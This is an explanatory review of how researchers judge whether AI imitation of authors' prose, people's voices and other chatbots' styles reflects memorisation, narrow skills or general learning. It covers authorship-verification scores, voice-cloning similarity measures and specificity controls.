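# Inferring Specialised Skills from AI Imitation of Style, Voice and Code

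## What imitation can show about an AI system's skills

A language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, can continue a story in a novelist's style. Speech systems can read a sentence aloud in a stranger's voice, and coding assistants can write working programs in many languages. This section uses "target" for the author, speaker or programming language that a system imitates. A good imitation does not show how the system produced it. The system may have stored examples of the target, learned a skill that works only for that target, or developed a broad ability to pick up patterns in general. The difference matters for copyright and affects how the system will handle a new target.

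### Four explanations of one passage

*EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) presents a way to steer a language model towards a chosen author's style. In one trial, the model was given only Jack London as its target and a five-word opening that pointed away from the material he is famous for. Four automatic style classifiers still all attributed the continuation to London. The longest span it shared with the London passages in the training data was short.

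The simplest explanation would be verbatim recall, in which the model reproduces stretches of its training text word for word. Models can do this. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) examines a model whose output followed a published book almost exactly, and concludes that "the only reasonable explanation is memorization of the book". London's case looks different because the overlap was low, and low overlap seems to be common in machine-written fiction. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of the habits of AI storytelling, screened 50,672 comparisons involving generated stories for exact runs of thirteen words and for looser near-copying, beyond what shuffled human stories share by chance. It marked 352 comparisons, or 0.70%, as high risk.

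A low count of copied words can rule out recall of wording, but a model may still be recalling other stored content, such as a plot. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that had been trained further on chosen texts and then put through "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove what they had absorbed. Word-for-word overlap fell more than resemblance in style and content did. Even when such models rarely reproduce a long sequence, they can still write stories that score as highly similar in narrative voice, characterisation or plot structure.

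A target-specific skill would be a learned ability to write like London that helps little with imitating other writers. A general learning substrate would combine knowledge of English, stories and how writers differ with an ability to adapt to a particular writer, so the system could imitate London in the same way as thousands of others.

The model may have made only a generic shift, say from chatbot prose towards "literary" prose, that happens to resemble London's writing. The *StoryScope* classifier told AI stories from human ones with a score of about 96 out of 100 (on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms), and removing the possible copies did not change the score. Because chatbot prose is so recognisable, readers may take any move away from it as a move towards a real author. The Common Reader's essay *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate* quotes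 a model's attempt at the South Korean novelist Han Kang: "Live, please live. Go on living and become my son." The essayist calls it definitely better and observes that the writing had stopped being predictable, bland and saccharine. This praises the model for leaving the chatbot voice behind, which is not yet evidence that it matched Han Kang's.

The four explanations part ways once someone changes the conditions.

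| Explanation | Unseen target | Swapped target | More training data | Internal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Fails, since there is no stored text | Works only where the model has stored the new target's text | Copying rises as the same text repeats | Blocking a stored passage removes the match |
| Target-specific skill | Fails, or falls back on a similar known target | Follows the target if a skill for it exists | Gains for that target, little for others | Damage hits one target and spares the rest |
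| General learning substrate | Succeeds, given enough examples | Follows the target | Gains spread across targets | Damage hits many targets together |
| Generic shift | Same "literary" output as before | Output hardly changes | Prose may improve but comes no closer to this target than to its peers | One change moves the output the same way for every target |

No single column settles the question. Changing the target author from London to Jane Austen exposes a generic shift, but a model with a separate skill for each author passes this test as easily as one with a general substrate. *EDITORS* ran this kind of swap, crossing 30 target authors with openings from all 30, for 900 continuations per model. A target the model has never seen does separate specific skills from a general substrate, but it is hard to guarantee that a target is unseen when training sets contain trillions of words.

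More than one of these explanations can apply to a single page of output. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, described a sample from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time. It began as a near-verbatim copy of a Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film, continued with an invented plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive, and ended as an amateur film review. Recall explains the opening but very little of the rest.

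Whether an ability is specific or general is also a matter of degree. An ability might help a system imitate only Dickens, Victorian novelists more broadly, or English fiction as a whole, and even the narrowest of these abilities would rely on general knowledge of English. Asking how quickly the benefit shrinks as the target changes is more informative than classifying the ability as specific or general.

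### Pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through the model. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, to make the correct token more likely. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Although style is not an explicit target, an author's habits help to predict that author's next word, so training rewards whatever captures them. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro) estimates that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and its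 training text, conservatively, 4 to 15 terabytes. Because the model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, it cannot be a lookup table for all of it. It can still store particular passages, and compression alone is no sign of understanding, since gzip, as Gilestro points out, also compresses text.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as one novelist's collected works, and it lastingly changes the model's weights. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025), a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights scored 0.971 for likeness to Jane Austen, while the best of four much larger models without that training scored 0.548. For Mark Twain the figures were 0.948 and 0.731. Either a skill specific to the target author or a general ability that prompting had failed to bring out would produce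 such a gap, and separate tests are needed to tell whether fine-tuning teaches an ability or elicits one. As nost observed, developers can get most of the benefit of fine-tuning by adjusting only a small class of weights called bias terms, which looks more like strengthening patterns the model could already recognise than like building new ones.

In-context learning adapts a model's output to examples or instructions in the prompt without changing the model's weights, and the adaptation does not carry over to a new prompt. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, its researchers typically supplied 10 to 100 solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. If someone pastes in a few pages by a diarist whose work has never been published, and the model continues them convincingly, it cannot have learned a skill specific to that diarist in training. This does not show how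 the adaptation happens inside the model.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity is expressed on a given occasion under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Similarly, the format of a prompt or a limit on the form of the answer can make a language model fail. A single pass or fail therefore shows little about competence, and even less when the task is imitation.

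A model's bad work may be an accurate imitation of a weak writer. GPT-3 and its relatives trained on text by thousands of people with widely varying knowledge, and predicting that text accurately requires reproducing the writers' mistakes. nost concluded that prompting tends to underestimate what a model could do in principle. If a prompt asks for a weak student's homework, wrong sums are the correct output and don't show whether the model can add.

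Successful imitation can lead us to credit an AI system with a skill too readily. Millière and Buckner illustrate this risk with a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine that converses like an adult because a huge team of programmers has stored a good reply to everything an interrogator could say. Its replies are faultless, but hardly any philosopher would call it intelligent, because it only looks them up. A student who finds the answer key online can likewise give correct answers without understanding the subject. The worry has some basis, because neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of items even when the labels are random and there is no principle to learn. Millière and Buckner propose starting from the null hypothesis that a language model works like Block's machine, then seeing what evidence can refute it. They think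 language models sometimes regurgitate text but also blend patterns flexibly enough to produce something new.

The opposite error is to deny a capacity because it fails to appear, or appears in an unfamiliar form. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure on a test always shows that the competence is missing. For example, GPT-3 translated French to English better when the prompt contained worked examples, but no one learns French from a hundred sentence pairs. A researcher writing as janus looked at the failures without examples and found that in many of them the model had produced a blank line or more French, rather than a bad translation. The model could already translate, and the examples mostly made it clear that translation was the task.

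*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Evaluators apply this double standard when they excuse a person's slips as noise but count a model's slips as proof of incompetence. Before concluding that a model cannot write like Dickens, they can give the same brief to people who write pastiche and test the results with the same classifier.

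Better evidence helps with both errors. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels. Behavioural tests score the output and work on any system, but recall and surface tricks can produce the same score as real ability. At the representational level, researchers train a small classifier to read a property off the model's internal activity. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. At the mechanistic level, they alter the internal activity and check whether the output changes to match. Mechanistic evidence is the strongest and the scarcest, partly because collecting it requires access to the model's weights. A test whose results hold up at all three levels has a good claim to construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to.

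### The argument over "mere mimicry"

The view at one end of the debate goes back to a post that nost wrote in July 2021 and published, unfinished, that November. A Tumblr bot that nost had run on increasingly large models, from 774 million to 6.1 billion weights, had produced 80,138 posts. After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost could no longer think of these models as knowing a fact or having mastered a skill, and saw only "stretches of success and failure at imitating ten thousand different kinds of people". The imitations seemed almost independent of one another, the work of "barely-coupled subsystems". Of the four explanations, this is closest to a large collection of target-specific skills with little underlying ability to connect them.

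The remark is important to the history of the subject, but the evidence behind it was one reader's impression, and the author rightly complains in the same post that judging models by how their samples feel is open to bias. By the time of publication, the author no longer endorsed every claim and had added notes conceding several points, including early results in which some abilities jumped suddenly with scale. The accompanying forecast, that larger models would not be smart in any way GPT-3 was not, was wrong. Gilestro cites a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think that worked through 700 open conjectures from Paul Erdős's problem collection and found new solutions to five, which mathematicians verified.

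The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that an AI system can have a real and general ability and still perform better on familiar kinds of text. McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer reasoning models do far better at such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is as text.

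Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, objects that "mere mimicry" can become a verdict that no evidence could change. A critic starts out convinced that some kind of being cannot have a capacity. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, the critic calls it imitation to preserve the conviction. Gilestro's most telling example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished neoclassical verse. In 1772 a panel of eighteen prominent citizens examined her and attested that she had written it. Thomas Jefferson later allowed that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley, but "it could not produce a poet", and it is hard to think of a poem that would have changed his mind.

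Gilestro asks sceptics to name what would change their minds. The criterion has to be testable and apply equally to humans and animals, and the sceptic has to fix it before the results come in. He applies the same standard to the objection that a model has seen the answers in training. Checking a particular test for overlap with the training data is good practice, but dismissing every result because the model was trained on a great deal of text would also discount the work of human mathematicians, who have seen similar problems before. He grants that several sceptical positions remain defensible under these conditions, for example that a model's words lack a connection to perception and action, or that benchmarks reward fluency more than the ability they are meant to measure.

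The argument is persuasive against a sceptic who claims that the system lacks some essence whose absence has no observable consequences. It has less force against someone who attributes the London passage to recall or a generic shift, because experiments can test and refute those claims. Refuting them still wouldn't show what kind of ability the system has. Much of Gilestro's evidence comes from board games, arithmetic and reasoning tests. It shows that some models compute more than surface word statistics, but leaves open whether imitating a given author depends on a narrow skill or a broad one. The word "mimicry" covers both cases, since a system with a superb general ability to adapt would still be imitating.

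### A precedent from human imitation

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. To copy a facial expression, an observer has to turn the sight of someone else's face into commands for their own facial muscles, which they cannot see. In *Imitation*, a 2005 review, Brass and Heyes called the proposed explanations of how people do this specialist and generalist. Specialist theories, also called transformational, propose a dedicated mechanism that converts what the observer sees into a common code and then into movement. Generalist theories explain imitation through ordinary learning. In the associative version, a person who repeatedly sees and performs an action at the same time, in a mirror or with a parent who copies them, comes to link the sight with the movement, and that link is enough for imitation.

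For decades the argument focused on newborns, since a baby less than an hour old has had no time to learn. A famous 1977 report found that newborns copy facial gestures. In the encyclopedia entry *Imitation*, Heyes (2024) contrasts this with a 2016 study that tested 100 newborns at four ages and found no imitation. That study used the strict procedure for such questions, which is the same as the swapped-target test. Researchers show one action on some trials and a different action on others, and check whether the response changes with the action.

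Training experiments tested the question in another way. People respond faster when they see a hand make the same movement they have to make. If general learning built that tendency, training in the opposite direction should undo it. In 2005 Heyes and colleagues had volunteers close a hand whenever they saw one open, and open it whenever they saw one close. Afterwards they found no significant advantage for matching movements. Two years later a second team trained people to move the index finger when they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. The muscles that responded when people only watched also switched. *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation* explains that the pairing must be responsible, because volunteers who practised matching movements saw and moved just as much, but their responses did not change.

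A larger experiment has since complicated the associative account. In *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?*, Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people the opposite-movement training and 40 the matching kind, and varied the delay between the observed action and the coloured cue that showed volunteers how to move. When the cue came 200 milliseconds after the action, opposite training cut the advantage for matching movements from 47 milliseconds to 23. When the cue and action came together, the advantage barely changed, from 23 milliseconds to 21. Genovese and colleagues suggest that there is a fast, rigid route and a slower one that retraining can change, though they say much longer training might alter the fast one too.

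## How similarity of writing style and voice is measured

The experiments on hand movements used reaction times and muscle responses to measure how far people's own movements followed what they saw. Prose and voices have no such ready measure, so evaluators of AI imitations have borrowed tools from forensic linguistics, where experts give evidence about who wrote a disputed text, and from speaker verification, where software checks whether a recording comes from a particular person. These tools score resemblance, but the score can also change for reasons unrelated to style or voice, such as the topic of an email or the noise on a recording.

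### Scoring a text against an author

In authorship attribution, a program picks the most likely writer of a text from a list of candidates. In authorship verification, it compares two texts and decides whether one person wrote both. An imitation usually passes attribution more easily, because the program must choose one of the candidates. It can attribute even a poor imitation to the imitated author if the text resembles the other candidates' writing even less.

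Both tasks start by turning text into numbers. A simple way is to count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, including spaces and punctuation. With n set to 3, "the hat" contains "the", "he ", "e h", " ha" and "hat". These counts reflect spelling, word endings, pet phrases and punctuation habits, and the program doesn't have to analyse grammar to get them. A weighting method called TF-IDF gives more weight to runs that are frequent in a text and less to runs that are common across all texts. The program then compares the two texts' lists of weights.

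The newer method uses a learned embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. LUAR, a widely used network of this kind, was trained on large collections of writing to give similar lists to texts by the same author and dissimilar lists to texts by different authors. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, so a distance between two embeddings has to be compared with reference distances. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) calculated these from the Amazon reviews of 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, two by different people were 0.371 apart, and a cut-off of 0.265 separated the groups best. An imitation passes if its distance from the imitated person's writing is below the cut-off. Given one same-author pair and one different-author pair, LUAR ranks the same-author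 pair as closer about 96% of the time, so even two texts by the same person sometimes fail.

Both methods can mistake topic for style. If someone always writes about gas pipelines, the methods may attribute another person's writing about gas pipelines to them. One remedy is to mask the content by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their part of speech, leaving only punctuation and small grammatical words unchanged. What remains can still identify a person. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He had noticed how often she used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists could tell their writing apart because the couple used semicolons for different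 grammatical purposes.

AI-text detection tests whether a human wrote a text, not which person wrote it. A text can pass as the right person's work in a verification test while a detector marks it as machine-written.

### Everyday authors

Famous novelists are awkward test cases because a model may have been trained on their books. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models imitate about 400 ordinary writers (journalists, Enron employees, Reddit users and bloggers). GPT-4.1 summarised a real text by each author. The model being tested received the summary and five other samples of the author's writing, and had to write a text from the summary in the author's style. As a baseline, four of the six models also did the task with only the summary.

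The attribution program chose among 50 to 150 candidates, depending on the genre, and an imitation succeeded if the program ranked the target author in its top five. The verification program compared each imitation with the real text behind the summary. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified each imitation as written by a human or not. The results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators, illustrate the general pattern. In each cell, the first figure is for the summary alone and the second is for the summary with five samples.

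| Genre | Target among top five candidates | Verified as same author | Detected as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% → 92% | 94% → 97% | 0% → 20% |
| Email | 29% → 60% | 86% → 96% | 2% → 54% |
| Forum posts | 19% → 36% | 53% → 66% | 1% → 21% |
| Blogs | 20% → 44% | 10% → 21% | 1% → 19% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate personal style in news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. However, even when Gemini saw no samples of a journalist's writing, the attribution program ranked that journalist in the top five for 88% of its articles, because journalists cover distinct subjects and the summary Gemini was given reveals the subject. The gain from adding samples is better evidence of imitation. In attribution, it was about 4 points for news, 31 for email, 16 for forum posts and 25 for blogs. News therefore has the highest scores but offers the least evidence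 that the model picked up anyone's style, though it had little room to improve because the program scored only 95% on genuine articles.

Zeng and Nini's experiment shows how much the source of the content matters. Like Wang and colleagues, they used Enron emails and tested GPT-4o, but they got nearly the opposite result. Wang and colleagues' verifiers had accepted 96% of GPT-4o's emails. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one fixed text, written by somebody else, in each target's style, so that the topic could not help. Six verification methods mostly rejected the results for emails, text messages and tweets. Elaborate prompts, including one where the model wrote five drafts and voted on them, did no better overall than a one-sentence instruction. The two teams used different verifiers, so topic may not be the whole explanation.

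LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations of Enron employees more reliably than it rejected emails by other real employees. This is odd, because an imitation should be closer to its target than a stranger's email is. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR was partly detecting machine-written text in general. If so, a bad score may mean that the output still sounds like a chatbot, even if it captures some of the author's style. Comparing the output with several possible targets, as the next section describes, helps to distinguish this from a failure to imitate the author.

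Raising the number of writing samples from two to ten barely changed the scores. Scores fell when the samples were on the same topic as the text to be written, with email attribution dropping from 69% to 36% on average across three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of samples shows too little of an author's range.

### Predictability and copying

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, compared four ways of prompting five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families: no examples (zero-shot), one example, several examples (few-shot) and text completion, in which the model continues a piece of the author's own writing. Their verifier combines character n-grams with embeddings and is right 97.5% of the time on academic essays. Few-shot prompts matched the author's style up to 23.5 times as often as zero-shot prompts. Since no success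 rate can exceed 100%, the zero-shot rate in that comparison was at most about 4%. The choice of prompt mattered more than the size of the model.

They also measured perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text token by token and gives each actual next token a probability. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

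If three tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Human essays in the study had an average perplexity of 29.5. Machine-written texts that matched the surface habits of the author's style averaged 15.2, so they were still much easier to predict.

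Perplexity depends on the model that does the predicting, so figures from different studies are not comparable. Researchers also disagree about what a low value means. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) treats low perplexity as a sign of natural language, whereas here it distinguishes machine text from human writing. Low perplexity can occur alongside a varied vocabulary. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations were less repetitive than the target authors' writing and used a wider range of words. The findings come from different models and genres, but both can be true, because a chatbot can use many different words that are each predictable in context, while people repeat phrases that nobody else would predict.

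Completion prompts gave the most striking score, 99.9% agreement with the original author's style. Copying could explain part of this, because a continuation on the same subject will reuse names, technical terms and set phrases from the opening. Each reuse raises a character n-gram score, whether or not the model has picked up the author's style. If a tester scores the opening together with the continuation, part of the match comes from the author's own text.

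Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the first 50 words of the real text to the prompt, or the first fifth if that was shorter, and scoring only what the model wrote afterwards. Averaged over three models, verification rose from 68% to 73% for forum posts but fell from 95% to 91% for email and from 19% to 15% for blogs, although GPTZero classified more of the output as human. These results don't refute Jemama and Kumar's figure, because the models and verifiers differ, but they make it unlikely that a genuine opening is generally enough to produce a near-perfect match. The low perplexity is weak evidence against wholesale copying, because copied human sentences, scored on their own, should be about as hard to predict as other human sentences. Scattered copied phrases could still raise an n-gram score without changing the perplexity much.

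Gupta and Ishihara found that Gemini 3 Pro copied sentences from the reviews it was given as examples. They gave six models available in January 2026 three reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. Gemini's reviews fell under the same-author cut-off 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0% for the other three models. Gupta and Ishihara then searched the output for reused sentences. Under the simpler of two prompts, 743 sentences in Gemini's reviews exactly matched a sentence in its examples. The same search between two halves of the reviewers' own work found 58 matches. A stern instruction not to copy reduced Gemini's count only to 690.

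Some copied sentences had a few words changed. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini produced "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". To catch such cases, the search also used a Jaccard score, which is the number of three-word runs two sentences share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two. These two sentences share five of ten runs, for a score of 0.5. Gupta and Ishihara averaged the highest score for each reviewer and got about 0.9 for Gemini, compared with 0.33 for the reviewers repeating themselves.

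The other five models mostly reused less of the reviewers' phrasing than the reviewers themselves did, so they were missing a real part of personal style. How much an author repeats from one text to the next is a better benchmark for an imitation than zero overlap.

The models' own styles also remained detectable. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell which of the six models, or a human, had written a review 87% of the time, although each model was supposed to write like a hundred different people. None of these scores replaces blind judgements by expert readers, which are discussed later, but they can show when a high rating has a superficial explanation.

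### Cloning a voice from a short recording

Voice cloning lets a user supply a recording of someone speaking, sometimes only a few seconds long, and hear any text in that voice. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes one such system, from the company MiniMax. A network called a speaker encoder compresses the recording into a fixed-length list of numbers. A second network takes that list and the text and predicts a sequence of audio tokens, 25 for each second of speech, much as a language model predicts words. A decoder turns the tokens into sound. The user does not have to transcribe the recording, and the system's weights do not change. The process closely resembles in-context learning, with a recording in place of written examples.

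To score a clone, evaluators usually turn to a different network, one that its developers trained to tell speakers apart. It produces a speaker embedding, a list of numbers summarising a voice, for the clone and another for a real recording. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b).

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how cosine similarity is calculated. If the real voice is (3, 4) and the clone is (4, 3), multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A third voice at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the real one, because 12 − 12 = 0. Doubling every number in an embedding does not change the similarity, which depends only on the vectors' directions. The distances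 between reviews above are 1 minus the cosine similarity.

A voice similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for two real recordings of the same person. On a public English test set, that baseline averaged 0.730. MiniMax's clones scored 0.692 when made from an untranscribed recording and 0.738 when the system also received a transcribed sample. On the Chinese set, both kinds of clone scored higher than the real recordings, with 0.783 and 0.799 against 0.750. This is probably because a clone stays close to the one recording it was made from, while a real person's voice varies from one recording to the next.

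### What the speaker score misses

Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tested seven common embedding systems by trying to predict measurable features of a voice from its embedding alone. Average pitch and the features behind timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch, were easy to recover. Speaking rate, the length of speech sounds, and variation in pitch and loudness mostly were not. This makes sense because the networks are built to tell people apart and need only enough cues to do that, but a good clone has to reproduce the other features too.

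The embeddings also captured information unrelated to the speaker's identity. Carbonneau and colleagues split one person's recordings into two groups and used the equal error rate to measure how well each system could tell them apart. This is the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. A rate of 0% means perfect separation, and 50% means chance, the correct result when both groups come from one person. Random groups gave about 50%. Separating short clips from long ones lowered the rate to between 30% and 39%. Adding heavy white noise to one group lowered it to 10% or less, so the systems treated a noisy recording as a different person. A clone can likewise get a lower similarity score because its audio is cleaner than the original.

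A cosine score largely ignores the rhythm of speech, and speaking rate alone would not fill the gap because many people talk at about the same speed. The team's alternative, U3D, sorts speech into groups of similar sounds and silences, records how long each one lasts, and calculates how far one speaker's pattern of durations would have to shift to become the other's. Two halves of one speaker's recordings were 2.15 apart on this measure. Speakers paired because they talked at nearly the same rate were 18.40 apart, almost as far as random pairs at 21.53, so rhythm does carry information about who is speaking.

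In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, using about 20 seconds of speech from each. In three of five embedding systems, the accented clones were reliably further from their originals than the standard clones were. But accented speakers' recordings also varied more among themselves, and when Yang and colleagues subtracted that variation, the difference between the groups disappeared in all five.

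In contrast to the embedding results, the 67 listeners rated the accented clones as less like their originals, though the difference was reliable for only two of the three systems. They also found clones easier to understand than the originals, especially when the speech was accented. Yang and colleagues suggest that cloning softens an accent, which makes the speech clearer and less like the speaker. The two groups of speakers came from different collections of recordings, so something other than accent may have contributed, but the listeners' ratings and the embedding results differed on the same audio.

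In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 Scottish and Australian listeners from the speakers' own regions. The listeners compared real and generated versions of the same sentences in four voices, rated speaker and accent separately, and marked the syllables where the accent slipped. Similarity scores from two speaker-embedding systems barely correlated with the listeners' ratings of speaker similarity (−0.11 and 0.05). None of the seven automatic measures correlated above 0.22 with the syllables that listeners marked. The study used only four voices, and Zhong and colleagues note that their noise reduction may have affected the scores.

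Listening tests can also miss accent errors. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis*, played Scottish listeners a barely altered recording of an Edinburgh speaker and a clone with noticeable accent errors. When asked only which was closer in accent to another Edinburgh speaker, the listeners showed no preference for the real speech. Preference for it reached 64% only after the team screened listeners, showed them the transcript and had them highlight the differences. In the same study, embedding similarity ranked seven systems in the expected order, but most of those systems were deliberately damaged versions of one model, and the damage affected the whole voice as well as the accent. Embedding similarity may therefore be good enough to detect a badly degraded system but still be a poor measure of whether a decent clone has kept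 someone's accent.

### Cloning a speaker who was absent from training

Despite these weaknesses in the scores, the inference about the unpublished diarist also holds for voices. If a clone resembles a speaker who was absent from the training data more than it resembles other speakers, the system must be applying something it learned from other voices rather than a skill specific to that person.

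MiniMax's method for making closer clones uses more recordings of one person. Engineers freeze the weights of the main network and adjust only the list of numbers that represents the speaker. All speakers share the network that turns this list into speech, so it can produce a new person's voice without a new mechanism.

When MiniMax's system successfully clones a voice, that gives no reason to think it could also learn to imitate a prose style, or even a birdsong, from a short example. MiniMax trained its speaker encoder together with its speech generator specifically to clone voices, using recordings in 32 languages. The result may be a highly specialised skill that covers many speakers.

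It is also hard to be sure that a speaker was absent from a model's training data. MiniMax took the voices for its multilingual test from Mozilla Common Voice, a public collection that developers can use for training. Zhong and colleagues made new recordings for their 2026 study partly to reduce this risk. The writing studies have the same problem, since the Enron emails have been public for about two decades and a language model may well have been trained on them.

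A new speaker may also sound like someone in the system's training data. A system that merely defaulted to the most similar training voice could get a respectable cosine score, because the score depends so heavily on pitch and timbre. Comparing the clone with the most similar training voices, as well as with the target, would reveal this. The accent studies hint that it does happen to some extent. On a five-point scale, Scottish listeners rated the two cloning systems' accents between 2.0 and 2.5 on average for both Scottish voices. A third system, which rebuilt the speech from the speaker's own articulation and so had far less to fill in, scored 3.6 and 3.9.

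## Testing whether an imitation follows its particular target

A cloned voice that resembles its target may resemble many other people just as closely. A specificity control checks for this by quantifying the swapped-target test. The tester produces a second output with a different target or none, keeping everything else the same, and scores its similarity to the original target. The tester then subtracts that score from the original output's score.

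Here is an example with invented numbers. A tester asks a model for a story in the style of author A, and the story scores 0.70 for similarity to A's real work. The tester makes the same request without naming an author, and the generic story scores 0.62 against A. The target-specific part is

0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08.

The other 0.62 reflects what A's stories share with any competent story. Whether a gain of 0.08 is large depends on how much improvement was possible. If two of A's own stories score 0.78 against each other on average, the largest gain we could expect was 0.16, and the model achieved half of it.

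The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. Suppose the tester asks for author B's style instead, and that story scores 0.58 against A. The gap is now 0.12, although the imitation of A is no better than before, because asking for B pulled the baseline story away from A. A gap over a wrong-target baseline is good evidence that the output depends on the target, but it can exaggerate how much the information about the right target helped. It is best to report both baselines, over enough targets that one lucky match can't decide the result.

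### Models that imitate other models

Language models are convenient targets because researchers can generate as much of their writing as they need. A chatbot also gives its name when a user asks what it is, and that name and its writing style usually occur together. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, Ziqian Zhong fine-tuned open models on 1,000 answers to everyday questions, after removing any that mentioned an AI model or company. OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude in 2.8% of samples after training on human answers, and in 52.8% after training on answers by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Zhong's explanation is that pretraining data now contains a lot of chatbot text, from which models learn both Claude's writing style and the name that goes with it. Rewriting Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested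 this way.

In that experiment, the answers were in the style of the model that produced them. In a follow-up in August 2026, researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer 1,000 prompts in the style of each of the other two. One version of the instructions named the model to imitate, and the other gave three anonymous examples of its answers. The researchers then fine-tuned three "student" models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, on the new answers. Six pairings of producer and target, two kinds of instruction and three students made 36 cross-imitation runs.

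Two classifiers measured which model's style a text had. One used surface features such as character runs, punctuation, formatting and length, and identified the right producer for 76.3% of unseen ordinary answers. The other, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, was right for 82.1%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The baseline was a student trained on the same producer's ordinary answers, so only the imitation differed. Against this baseline, DeBERTa's score for the imitated model rose by 13.71 percentage points in the training answers and by 10.64 points in what the students wrote afterwards. The students claimed to be the imitated model only 0.28 points more often (95% confidence interval −1.62 to 2.18). They still claimed the producer's name 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did.

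A student's writing style alone did not determine which model it claimed to be. The clearest evidence came from Gemini imitating GPT-4o from examples, which the researchers repeated with three random seeds. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT-4o, while their claims to be a GPT model fell by 2.46 points, a change small enough to be chance.

One possible explanation is that the producer leaves a subtler trace that survives the imitation. Anthropic has studied a related effect called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them. Anthropic's theorem requires teacher and student to start from the same initial weights, so it does not cover students from other model families. A simpler explanation is that the imitations were incomplete. DeBERTa still gave the producer the highest score in 35 of the 36 runs, so the students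 may have been naming the model they still resembled most. The main evidence against this is that students whose writing moved further towards the target were no more likely to claim its name.

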